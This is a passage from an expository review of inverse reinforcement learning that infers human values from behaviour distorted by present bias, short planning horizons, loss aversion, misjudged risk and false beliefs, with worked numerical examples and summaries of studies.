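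This ambiguity matters more than it did for exponential discounters. Suppose two people go to the gym. One has the original rewards, and the other joined mainly for the sauna, which that person visits on the way home.

| | Original | Sauna lover |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | −1 | −1 |
| Going straight home | 0 | 0 |
| Exercising | −16 | 3 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Going home from the gym | 0 | 4 |
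| Value of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising minus going home, at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan with γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Both people buy 73% of the time and exercise 27% of the time once they are at the gym, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But someone who wanted to help them follow a consistent long-term plan would push the original person to exercise and leave the sauna lover alone.

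Skalse and Abate prove that this is the usual situation. Their theorem applies to any task where at least one action affects the chance of reaching some later state, which includes nearly all tasks. Unless d(1) = γ, for every reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behavior but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with γ. Even when d(1) = γ, the same ambiguity arises in some environments if d(t) departs from exponential discounting at any delay that could occur in the task. These results hold for all three types.

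Part of the problem arises even without hyperbolic discounting, since the commuter's two reward functions also led to different plans once γ changed. A helper can avoid this with an exponential discounter by planning with that person's own γ, but can't do so with a hyperbolic discounter, because no γ matches the way that person discounts.

The theorems have two conditions. First, the task must be episodic, meaning that it always ends within a fixed number of steps. Hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so an endless task could have infinite value. Second, the reward function must be able to assign any number to any step, so that going home from the gym can be worth 4 while going straight home is worth 0.

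If the observer can restrict the rewards, the picture may be much better. Suppose the observer knows that paying costs 1 and that going home is worth 0 from anywhere. With E for the effort of exercising and B for the benefit, the naive person's two choices give two equations:

E + B/2 = −1 (at the gym)

−1 + E/2 + B/3 = 1 (at the start)

The only solution is E = −16 and B = 30, the true rewards. An exponential discounter's choices wouldn't reveal both numbers, because the value of the workout at the start is γ times its value at the gym, so the purchase adds no information about E and B. The inconsistency helps because the person weighs E against B differently at the start than at the gym. This is another example of Chan and colleagues' finding that a known bias can reveal more than optimal behavior. The calculation is fairly sensitive to the price, however. If the true price were 1.1 instead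 of 1, the estimate of B would be off by 1.2.

### Short planning horizons

A short planning horizon can also make people change their plans. Skalse and Abate treat it as a discount function that is 1 up to some number of steps and 0 after that. At the start, a person who looks only one step ahead counts the price of the gym membership and the effort of exercising, which total −17, but not the benefit, so they don't buy. If a friend gives them a membership, they count the effort and the benefit, which total 14, so they exercise. The naive person does the reverse, buying the membership but not using it.

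An observer who only sees someone decline a membership therefore can't tell whether that person is a short-sighted planner, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, or someone who gets nothing out of exercise. Two offers would distinguish the three. Only the short-sighted planner would exercise if given a free membership. Only the sophisticated discounter would sign a contract at the start that forces them to exercise, because signing is worth 1 to them and not signing is worth 0.

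How far ahead people plan also varies from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite earlier experiments in which time pressure made people plan less deeply and a large loss stopped them from considering what lay beyond it. They built this variation into IRL and tested the method on two simulated road tasks, with 52 people crossing a street and 47 overtaking cars on a highway. The method learns one reward function, trains a separate policy for each of several planning depths, and then fits how likely each depth is in each situation. The depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for drivers.

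On trips held back for testing, the method's top guess matched the pedestrian's action 64.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for a standard IRL method that doesn't limit planning. For drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Fixing the planning depth for the whole trip, instead of letting it vary, lowered accuracy to 61.7% for pedestrians and 67.5% for drivers. Plain imitation, which learns no reward function, was more accurate than all of these, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

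Kim and colleagues also compared the rewards inferred by their method and the standard one, which is the more relevant comparison for value learning. The average correlation was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, only slightly lower than the correlation between two training runs of the same method. Modeling foresight therefore improved the predictions a good deal but changed the inferred rewards rather little. Nobody knows what the participants really wanted, so the study can't show which rewards were closer to the truth.

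It is also uncertain whether the method measures foresight. Each policy includes a learned estimate of everything beyond its horizon, so a "depth" of 2 steps doesn't mean the person ignores the third. Pedestrians with higher anxiety scores showed less variation in depth (correlation −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for task performance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a better test would be to change people's foresight directly, for example by putting them under time pressure.

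### Estimating present bias from real choices

Economists usually replace the hyperbola with a simpler formula that has a similar effect. A person values a stream of rewards u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on at

u₀ + b(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and b, the present-bias factor, further discounts everything that isn't immediate. (Economists write b as β, which in IRL usually stands for the noise parameter.) With b = 1, this is exponential discounting. With b = 0.5 and δ = 1, the gym plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × 14 = 6 at the start, but once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1, so they abandon the plan in this model too.

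Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied this formula to women's decisions about mammograms, which are unpleasant now and may prevent illness later. They added a third number, the b that a woman expects to have in the future, to measure naivety. To estimate these numbers, they needed something that changes a woman's future risks but not how unpleasant the test is. They used, among other things, whether her mother was alive or had lived past 70. If two women find the test equally unpleasant but face different risks, the difference in their choices shows how much weight they give to the future.

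Fang and Wang estimated b at about 0.72 and the expected b at about 0.99. The women discounted everything in the future by an extra 28% but expected to be almost free of this bias next time. That would help explain why nearly a quarter of women were not having mammograms as recommended. Estimates for other groups differ widely. Fang and Wang mention an earlier study of single mothers' decisions about work and welfare, in which Fang and Dan Silverman estimated b at 0.338.

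Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed a serious gap in the theory behind the mammogram estimates. The published version, Fang and Wang (2015), includes a proof that "almost all" data sets determine the three numbers, meaning that any exceptions take up zero volume in the space of conceivable data sets. But the data sets that the model can generate also take up zero volume, so all of them could be exceptions. The proof relies on having more equations than unknowns, which isn't enough. For example, three measurements of the sum of two numbers give three equations for two unknowns but don't reveal either number. Abbring and Daljord refuted the proof but didn't show that the estimates are wrong.

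*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) gives a partial replacement. It first proves that without further assumptions, any b and δ can fit any set of choices, given suitable rewards. It then studies sophisticated people and assumes that the observer knows of two pairs of situations in which an action has the same immediate reward but different consequences. Under that assumption, only a finite number of combinations of b and δ fit, except in some special cases, and each combination has a single reward function. The proof doesn't readily extend to people who are naive about their bias, as the women in the mammogram study appeared to be.

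Even when the data determine b and δ in principle, a realistic sample mostly reveals their product. A choice between now and the next period depends only on bδ, which is 0.684 both for a person with b = 0.72 and δ = 0.95 and for one with b = 0.9 and δ = 0.76. The two differ only in how they weigh rewards further ahead. A reward two periods away has a weight of 0.65 for the first person and 0.52 for the second. The difference matters to an observer trying to help, because the first person has a strong present bias and the second is mostly just impatient.

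Abbring and colleagues recommend looking more directly for preference reversals, like the switch from the $110 to the $100. A willingness to restrict one's own future choices is also evidence of present bias, as when someone locks up savings to avoid spending them. Neither is conclusive. Someone with an unexpected bill might take the $100 without any present bias, and a completely naive person never pays for a commitment because they don't expect to need one.

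### When scrolling conflicts with considered wants

Online platforms infer what huge numbers of people want from their behavior, much of which is impulsive. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues in general terms that clicks and views over-represent fast emotional reactions, so recommender systems trained on them learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) analyze the problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume that the platform sincerely tries to make its users happy, and show that it can still fail.

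In their model, a user looks at one item after another. The user's reflective side gets a value v from each item for as long as it is interested, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Time spent elsewhere is worth W per item. The impulsive side doesn't plan at all. With probability p, an item hooks it, and the user goes on to the next item whether or not the reflective side wants to. On average, a user who visits the platform has a session of

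1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items

and gets a net value, by the reflective side's standards, of

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the part where they can't stop. The user's reflective side foresees both parts and doesn't open the app if the net value is negative.

Suppose v = 6 and W = 1, and compare two kinds of content.

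| q | p | Items wanted | Extra items | Average session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1 |

Both kinds of content produce the same distribution of session lengths, because each session combines the same two random waiting times. A platform that measures only session length therefore can't tell which kind it is serving. If it makes the second kind more gripping, sessions get longer until p passes about 0.91, when the net value becomes negative and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

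More gripping content is sometimes better. If the items that hook people are also more enjoyable, then as p increases, net value can rise at first and then fall, while sessions keep getting longer. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the two situations to salad and potato chips. A good host can refill the salad bowl whenever it is empty, but needs to be more careful with the chips.

Behavior that the reflective side controls is more informative than session length. In this model, that side decides whether to visit, so a platform should worry if its sessions are getting longer while fewer people come. A forced break gives the reflective side a chance to end the session. If many users leave then, they were probably staying on impulse.

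### Whose preference counts

In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones and treat the impulsive side as an obstacle. Evans and colleagues similarly define the walker's preference by the total reward before discounting. Skalse and Abate are more cautious, and say that once preferences change over time, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

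The gym-goer example shows how much this choice matters. The workout plan is worth 1 to the person about to buy the membership, exercising is worth −1 to the person standing in the gym, and the whole plan is worth 13 without discounting. Siding with "the earlier self" is ambiguous, because there are many earlier selves and they can disagree. If the benefit were 24 instead of 30, the plan would be worth −1 to the person about to buy the membership but 0.17 to the same person one step earlier.

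Preferences about plans are more stable when viewed from a distance, which is one reason to trust them. As a hyperbolic discounter looks further ahead, the weights on neighboring steps become almost equal, so the person's ranking of plans approaches the ranking without discounting. In the economists' formula, b drops out when all the rewards are in the future, leaving only δ. Fang and Wang use this to define long-run preferences as those of someone looking ahead from a time when present bias is irrelevant. The person's preferences at all these distances agree with one another, but once in the gym, the person wants an exception for that day only.

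On the other hand, the later self has to do the exercise and may know things the earlier self didn't, such as that the gym is unpleasant or that the person is ill. Changing a plan because of new information isn't inconsistent, and an assistant that enforced the old plan would be making a mistake. Repeated behavior helps distinguish learning from inconsistency. Someone who has learned that they dislike the gym stops buying memberships, while a naive person buys another the next January and again doesn't use it.

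Repeated behavior can show that a person's selves at different times disagree, but not which self is right. Preferring the long view is a normative assumption, and it isn't obviously correct, because a person who always followed it would never take an unplanned evening off.

A helper can sometimes avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later selves by finding an option that both accept. If listening to a podcast during the workout gives the gym-goer enjoyment worth 2, exercising is worth −14 + 15 = 1 at the gym, and the plan is worth −1 − 7 + 10 = 2 at the start. The gym-goer then wants to exercise both when buying the membership and when it is time to use it.

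## Inferring values from people who are loss-averse or misjudge risk

The gym-goer's choices depended on when the effort and benefit would come. People's choices can also depend on whether an outcome looks like a gain or a loss, and on how likely it seems. Someone who turns down a good bet may hate losing or overestimate their chance of losing. An observer who ignores both possibilities will conclude that they didn't want the prize.

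The best-known description of how people make choices when they are loss-averse or misjudge risk is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. Most IRL methods assume that people are risk-neutral, meaning they care about an action's average reward and not how widely the results vary.

### How prospect theory works

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, usually what they already have or what they expected to get. An employee who expected a bonus of $1,000 and receives $600 may experience it as a loss of $400. If x is the gain or loss, its value is

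v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

λ measures loss aversion, which is present when λ is above 1. α is usually below 1, which makes people less sensitive to each further dollar, so that the step from $100 to $200 matters more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ below 1, rare outcomes get too much weight and likely ones too little. If a gamble has several possible gains, the best one gets the weight w(p₁), the next best gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on.

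*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) gives the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman found in 1992: α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%, and a 95% chance counts as 79%.

The earlier coin toss pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Gaining $150 has a value of 82, and losing $100 has a value of −129. The 50% chance is weighted as 0.42 for the gain and 0.45 for the loss, so the toss is worth about −24. Someone with these parameters would refuse it, although it gains $25 on average.

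### A favorable bet and a false dislike

Suppose a friend offers someone a different toss. On heads they get a concert ticket, which is worth $110 to them, and on tails they pay $100. This bet gains $5 on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, let this person weigh probabilities correctly and have α = 1, but count losses 2.25 times. The toss is then worth

0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −57.5

With β = 0.02 per dollar, they accept such a toss 24% of the time. A risk-neutral observer who knows β and sees this rate solves 0.5x − 50 = −57.5 for the ticket's value, x, and gets −15. The observer concludes that this person would pay $15 to avoid a concert they would love to attend. An assistant that believed this would turn down a free ticket worth $110 to them.

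As with the cafeteria customer, assuming a different β doesn't correct the error. With β = 0.04 the estimate rises to $42.50, but no positive β can bring it above $100.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this kind of error matters for a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. Simulated users compared pairs of robot actions, each with 50 possible results that varied in features such as progress toward the goal and number of collisions. Some users were risk-neutral, while others followed prospect theory with either the 1992 parameters or more extreme ones (λ = 3). One learner assumed that users were risk-neutral, and another estimated the prospect-theory parameters together with the user's reward.

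For the prospect-theory users, the second learner's regret in new scenes fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the risk-neutral learner's stayed higher. For the risk-neutral users, the risk-neutral learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate. Tung and colleagues scored the actions each learner chose rather than checking the inferred rewards directly, and they left tests with real people for later.

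The observer can find the ticket's value more simply by offering the person a choice between the ticket and some amount of cash, both free and guaranteed, and varying the amount. Neither option involves loss or chance, so loss aversion and misjudged odds can't affect the choice.

### Telling the explanations apart

To predict a person's risky choices, an observer also has to know why the person refuses the bet. The table shows three people who all refuse the coin toss that wins $150 or loses $100, and what each does in two other cases.

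| Why they refuse | Toss for $15 or −$10 | $100 for sure, or a toss for $250 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Losses count double | Refuses | Takes the toss |
| Each extra dollar matters less (utility 1 − exp(−0.0035x)) | Accepts | Takes the $100 |
| Treats tails as 62% likely | Refuses | Takes the $100 |

Cutting the stakes to a tenth identifies the person with curved utility, because the curve is almost straight over small amounts. The last column adds $100 to every outcome of the original choice, so no outcome is a loss and loss aversion has no effect. For the same reason, an observer can measure λ only with gambles that mix gains and losses. *Theory as data compression* (2026) leaves λ out of its models of risky choice because each of its gambles contains only gains or only losses.

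The second explanation makes implausible predictions about large stakes. Someone with that utility function would refuse any coin toss that could cost them $200, even if heads paid a million dollars. Matthew Rabin proved a general version of this result in 2000. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites his result as a drawback of modeling caution with this kind of utility function.

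Varying the odds separates curvature from the weighting of probabilities. With α = 0.88 and accurate weights, a 5% chance of $100 is worth about $3 in cash. With the 1992 weights it is worth about $10, so someone who would rather have the gamble than $5 is probably overweighting the small chance. Coin tosses can't reveal this overweighting because they use only one probability.

The reference point is harder to identify. The test in the last column works only if the person doesn't yet think of the $100 as theirs. Someone who already does sees the toss as a chance to win $150 or lose $100, and refuses as before. The observer might then mistake loss aversion for pessimism about the odds. To test whether ownership makes a difference, the observer could hand over the $100 a week before the toss in some cases and offer it only at the moment of choice in others.

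*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) addresses part of this problem in IRL. In its model, the demonstrator maximizes the average of U(total reward), where the reward function describes the task and the utility function U describes the demonstrator's attitude to risk. If nothing in the environment is random, U does not affect the best policy. Behavior in predictable situations can therefore reveal the reward regardless of risk attitude, as with the choice between the ticket and the cash.

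Lazzati and Metelli then assume that the reward is known and ask what can be inferred about U from behavior. Behavior in one environment is generally consistent with many candidates for U, and two of them can imply entirely different policies once the odds or the rewards change. They prove that an observer who saw the demonstrator's optimal policies under all possible odds and rewards could determine U uniquely. No one will observe nearly that much, but the result supports the practical advice to vary both the odds and the rewards.

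Lazzati and Metelli's model also allows choices to depend on past winnings. Someone with €1,000 in their wallet may gamble on €150 or nothing, while someone with an empty wallet takes a certain €50. They asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small five-step game with money, and 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had already won. Standard IRL models can't represent this because they let choices depend only on the current state. However, a reference point that moves as people win could produce the same answers, so the result doesn't show that a utility function is the cause.

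### Drivers behind an erratic car

Two studies by overlapping teams inferred drivers' attitudes to risk together with their goals. Both model a driver as considering a set of probability distributions over what might happen, and acting to keep the average loss low under the worst of them. The driver is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true distribution, and plans for the worst possible outcome if it contains every distribution.

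This description covers people who dislike not knowing the odds as well as people who dislike risk. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, people could win $10 by drawing a ball of the winning color from either of two urns. Whichever color won, they preferred the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to the one with an unknown mix. No single belief about the unknown mix explains why they preferred the first urn for both colors, but a set of beliefs does.

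In Majumdar, Singh and colleagues' *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017), ten participants steered a simulated car with a joystick and tried to stay as close as possible behind another car without passing it. Every two seconds the lead car picked one of five maneuvers at random, and it slowed down only 2.5% of the time. The participants knew the maneuvers and their timing but not the probabilities. One participant dropped well back before each maneuver and then closed the gap, while another stayed close throughout.

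A driver who drops back may think a collision would be terrible, or may think the other car is likely to brake. The two are hard to tell apart because a 30% chance of a cost of 10 and a 60% chance of a cost of 5 have the same expected cost, 3. Majumdar and colleagues separated them by using the moments after each of the other car's maneuvers, when its movements were predictable. They inferred the driver's costs from how the driver reacted in those moments, then inferred the driver's risk attitude from how the driver had prepared for the maneuver.

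Majumdar and colleagues trained the models on one minute of each participant's driving and tested them on another. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader better than a risk-neutral one for 8 of the 10 participants, with errors up to about 30% smaller. But for one participant its error was about twice as large (11.6 against 5.6), because it had inferred a set that contained nearly every distribution. This result makes the two models' average errors almost equal, at 5.9 and 6.0. They suggest that one minute of driving was too little data for this participant.

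Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten participants in a more realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The leader now chose among four maneuvers every 1.5 seconds and braked 30% of the time. The researchers again used one minute of driving for training and one for testing. The risk-sensitive model reduced the error in following distance for every participant, by 2.6% to 22%, with an average of about 11%. The largest improvement was for a participant who stayed about six car lengths back. According to the model, this person acted as if the chance of braking were between 50% and 85%.

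Singh and colleagues also report the goals each model inferred. For one cautious participant, the risk-sensitive model gave a weight of 0.64 to not falling too far behind and 0.07 to not getting too close, while the risk-neutral model gave 0.23 and 0.19. The risk-neutral model attributed some of the driver's caution to caring less about keeping up and more about keeping clear, much as the observer of the ticket bet inferred that the person disliked concerts. For the participant who stayed six car lengths back, the two models' inferred weights were mostly similar, although their predictions were very different.

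Both studies tested prediction, and they can't show which model recovered the drivers' values because nobody knows how much each participant cared about a collision or a gap. The instructions gave everyone the same goals but didn't say how much weight to give each one. The inferred attitudes to risk may also reflect beliefs about the odds, which participants had to learn from a short practice session. Someone who acted as if braking were likely may simply have believed that it was.

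*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), infers both the average of a demonstrator's rewards and how much they vary, but not how cautious the demonstrator is. The researchers fix the risk attitude in advance, in most experiments by planning for the average of the worst 5% of results.

### A yellow light and a tower of cups

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) replaced each action's average reward in the noisy choice rule with its prospect-theory value. They compared this model with the risk-neutral noisy model in two tasks.

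In the first, 30 people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for a late return. The chance that the light would turn red was either 95% or 5%. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about this chance and whether they had to answer within eight seconds. In every condition, most people chose to stop, even when the chance of a red light was 5% and accelerating was better on average. When one option was much better than the other, 93% of choices were optimal, so participants were trying to do well.

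The two models fitted about equally well at 95%, but the prospect-theory model fitted much better at 5%. Loss aversion doesn't obviously explain the difference. If the driver sees both the ticket and the late fee as losses, λ multiplies both and cancels out, leaving mainly the weight the driver gives to the small chance. A risk-neutral driver would pay at most $25 to avoid a 5% risk of a $500 ticket, while a driver with the 1992 parameters would pay about $41.

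In the second task, people worked with a robot arm to stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues then brought ten people into the lab, where 75% of the towers were stable. A robot with the noisy model predicted that its partner would build the unstable tower, and it often reached for the cup its partner wanted. When the robot used the prospect-theory model, people finished sooner, the arm traveled a shorter distance, and people rated the work as more efficient.

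In the cup task, the predicted choice depends on the reference point. When outcomes are measured from zero, the 1992 parameters give the unstable tower a value of 15.7 and the stable tower 14.0, so people should choose the unstable one. If people already count on the certain 20 points, a collapse becomes a loss of 20. The unstable tower is then worth about −8 and the stable tower 0, so they should choose the stable one. A value function with α below 0.97 and no misweighting of probabilities also predicts the stable tower, so we can't tell from that choice alone which explanation is correct.

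In the survey and the driving task, Kwon and colleagues scored each model on the same choices they had fitted it to. This favors the model with more parameters, which they acknowledge could overfit when data are scarce. The lab results are stronger evidence that the model is useful for working alongside people. Neither task tested whether values could be recovered, because the researchers set the points and fines and gave them to both models.

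### A mistake to correct or part of what people want

An observer who has separated loss aversion from the value of the ticket can stop turning down free tickets without deciding whether loss aversion is a mistake. Someone choosing whether to accept the $150 toss on another person's behalf has to decide. If a loss really hurts that person twice as much as an equal gain pleases them, accepting the toss leaves them worse off by 25 on average. If they only expect it to hurt that much, and it actually hurts as much as an equal gain pleases, accepting leaves them better off by 25 on average.

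Ryan Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) tested whether the usual patterns depend on risk at all. Participants valued lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. In an example from the blog Data Colada, the lottery is a 10% chance of $25, and its mirror is 10% of $25 for certain, or $2.50. The mirror carries no risk, so a person who values it at anything other than $2.50 has made an error. Oprea found that people valued the mirrors much like the lotteries, with apparent loss aversion even where nobody could lose anything. The people who showed these patterns most strongly in one task also tended to show them in the other. Oprea concluded that much of the behavior behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated options.

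Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalyzed the data and attributed the result to a confusing experiment. They found that 75% of participants made a mistake on the comprehension questions, and that the match between lotteries and mirrors came from these participants, who also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Oprea replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the match disappears only in the median of the remaining quarter and persists in their average. Oprea considers the median a poor summary of such data.

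The dispute is partly about what caused the confusion. If the instructions caused it, the mirrors provide little evidence about choices outside the laboratory. If people were confused because the options were hard to value, they will make similar errors with insurance policies and pension plans. In either case, the mirror is a useful test for a single person. Someone who refuses the $150 toss but values its mirror at $25 understands the arithmetic and dislikes something about the risk. Judging whether that dislike is wise still requires a normative assumption.

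Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, work out what follows from each judgment and apply the results to retirement in Germany, where the official retirement age serves as a reference point. They find that raising this age slightly improves welfare, while the effect of paying people to retire later is ambiguous. In an earlier version, they explain that the effects of changing prices depend strongly on whether reference dependence is a bias. Lowering people's reference points generally helps, as long as it has no bad side effects.

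Designers of AI systems make the same judgment, sometimes without discussing it. Tung and colleagues treat the simulated user's own choice as the right answer, so their robot accommodates both loss aversion and misweighted odds. Kwon and colleagues' robot helps its partner build the stable tower, even though the participants' task was to earn as many points as possible.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) takes the opposite position on probabilities and changes the numbers a system reports so that the user's distorted impression matches the real chance. With γ = 0.71, a system would report a 5% risk as about 1.6%. This corrects the decision if overweighting is an error, but the reported number is false and could mislead a user who reads probabilities accurately or really wants extra protection against rare disasters. A system could instead give the risk as a frequency, such as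 "19 of the last 380 cars", as Kwon and colleagues did in one condition, but most of their participants still stopped.

An assistant that accepts loss aversion as a real preference still has to decide which losses the preference applies to. Someone who counts losses double refuses the $150 toss each time it comes up. But if the assistant could accept it 100 times over a year, they would gain $2,500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of ending the year behind. If they judge by the yearly total, the same loss-averse person should want the assistant to accept every time, so whether they want this depends on how often they look at the account.

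## Inferring values from people with false beliefs about their situation

A driver who stays six car lengths behind another car may dislike risk, or may overestimate how often that car brakes. People with false beliefs can choose sensibly given those beliefs and still get bad results. An observer who doesn't know what they believe can mistake the effects of a false belief for a preference.

To model such a person, the observer keeps the noisily rational choice rule but replaces the true transition probabilities P with the person's own, P̂:

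Q̂(s,a) = Σ P̂(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ V̂(s′) ]

V̂(s) = log Σ exp(Q̂(s,a))

The person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q̂(s,a)), but P determines what happens next.

The student thinks that a week off leaves the chance of meeting the deadline at 90%, when it really falls to 30%. Waiting seems better by 1, so with β = 1 the student waits 73% of the time. An observer who assumes the student knows the true odds solves 1 − 0.54r = 1 for the paper's value, r, and concludes that the paper is worth nothing. An observer who knows about the false belief avoids this error but still can't tell what the paper is worth, because someone who thinks waiting is harmless waits 73% of the time whether the paper is worth 10 or 1,000.

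The observer could learn more from the student's behavior if the student's belief were less extreme. If the student thought the chance fell to 80%, they would wait 52% of the time. An observer who knew this belief would correctly infer that the paper is worth 10, while one who assumed the true odds would infer a value of about 1.7.

### When ignorance looks like preference

People can also be wrong about the facts of their situation. Evans and colleagues studied simulated walkers that could be unsure which restaurants were open. Each walker started with a probability that each restaurant was open and updated it by Bayes' rule as it saw more.

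Alice ate at the donut store D2 instead of the nearer branch, D1. She may have thought D1 was closed, or not known about it. One participant who explained her walk wrote, "He did not know there was a closer location". An observer who assumes she knew D1 was open might instead conclude that she likes D2 better, and an assistant that made that mistake would keep sending her to the farther store.

Beth's detour to the Vegetarian Cafe took her past a Noodle Shop. She may have been avoiding temptation, but if the Noodle Shop was closed, she may instead have set out for noodles and settled for the cafe. Suppose the cafe is worth 4 to her, the noodles are worth N, and the extra walking costs 1. If she thinks the shop is open with probability p, and would go on to the cafe if it wasn't, the detour is better than the direct route by p(N − 4) − 1.

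With p = 0.9 and β = 1, she takes the detour 99% of the time if N is 10 and 27% of the time if N is 4, so a single detour favors the higher value by 3.7 to 1. With p = 0, she takes it 27% of the time whatever the noodles are worth. Evans and colleagues found the same pattern with their program. Beth's walk suggested that she strongly liked noodles only if she was confident that the shop was open, and otherwise gave no evidence about noodles.

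### Learning beliefs from known goals

If an observer knows a person's goal, the person's mistakes show what they believe. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used this to learn people's beliefs from tasks with known rewards. They then used those beliefs to interpret the same people's actions when the goal was unknown.

In the first stage, each task has its own reward function and its own values Q̂, but all the tasks share one P̂. The algorithm searches for the P̂ that makes the recorded actions most likely, with a penalty whenever a task's values don't follow from P̂ through the equations above. One task usually isn't enough, because almost anything the person does can be explained by a P̂ in which they expect every action to lead straight to the target. With several targets, the same P̂ has to explain the person's actions in every task.

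Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the beliefs to confusions between actions. A person may then think the left button does what the down button really does, but can't expect a button to do something that no button does.

They tested the method on simulated users moving around a 7-by-7 grid with scrambled controls. Any square could be the target, and the algorithm received 1,000 attempts per training task. It learned the users' beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew, and did much better when the controls were scrambled in the same way everywhere. The restriction to confused actions sometimes helped when the scrambling was uniform, but had mixed effects when it varied from square to square.

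In another simulation, the arrow keys changed an object's acceleration, but the user believed that the keys set its velocity and that inertia didn't exist. This user kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. The algorithm correctly recovered both false beliefs.

Reddy and colleagues also used the scrambled grid to test value learning. A user who wants to reach the left edge but confuses left and right keeps moving right. Ordinary IRL with the true dynamics treats this as evidence that the user wants to be on the right, and in the simulation it failed to learn the users' rewards. When given the beliefs learned in the first stage, it recovered accurate rewards. Reddy and colleagues also tried learning rewards and beliefs together, with a variant of the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). This did better than chance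 but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Because the simulated users chose exactly as the model assumes, the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't measure how often they hold for people.

### Landing a spacecraft with the wrong physics

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a separate task. Each person practiced for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. The algorithm looked for the players' beliefs among 100 random settings of the game's seven physics parameters.

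The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their actions made the most sense in a slower version of the game. The assistance method used this version to work out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would come closest to taking it there under the real physics. The method didn't require information about where the player wanted to land.

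With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also switched between actions more freely, making 84 per minute instead of 18. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This is good evidence that the fitted beliefs were useful, but it doesn't establish that the players held them. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. That person would also benefit from the assistance, which reduced the craft's average speed by 30%. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to think through. Mistaking clumsiness for a false belief could distort later inferences about what someone wants. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward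 Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) found in simulation that wrong assumptions about a person's skill led to wrong estimates of their preferences.

The method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, but a player who is still learning the controls has different beliefs in the first round than in the forty-fifth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* finds this limitation in several approaches of this kind.

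### Known goals outside the laboratory

Tennis players have a clear goal and plenty of practice. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied whether elite professionals aim their serves to the receiver's left, to the right, or at the body. Assuming that servers want to win, they estimated what chance of success each server must have assigned to each direction.

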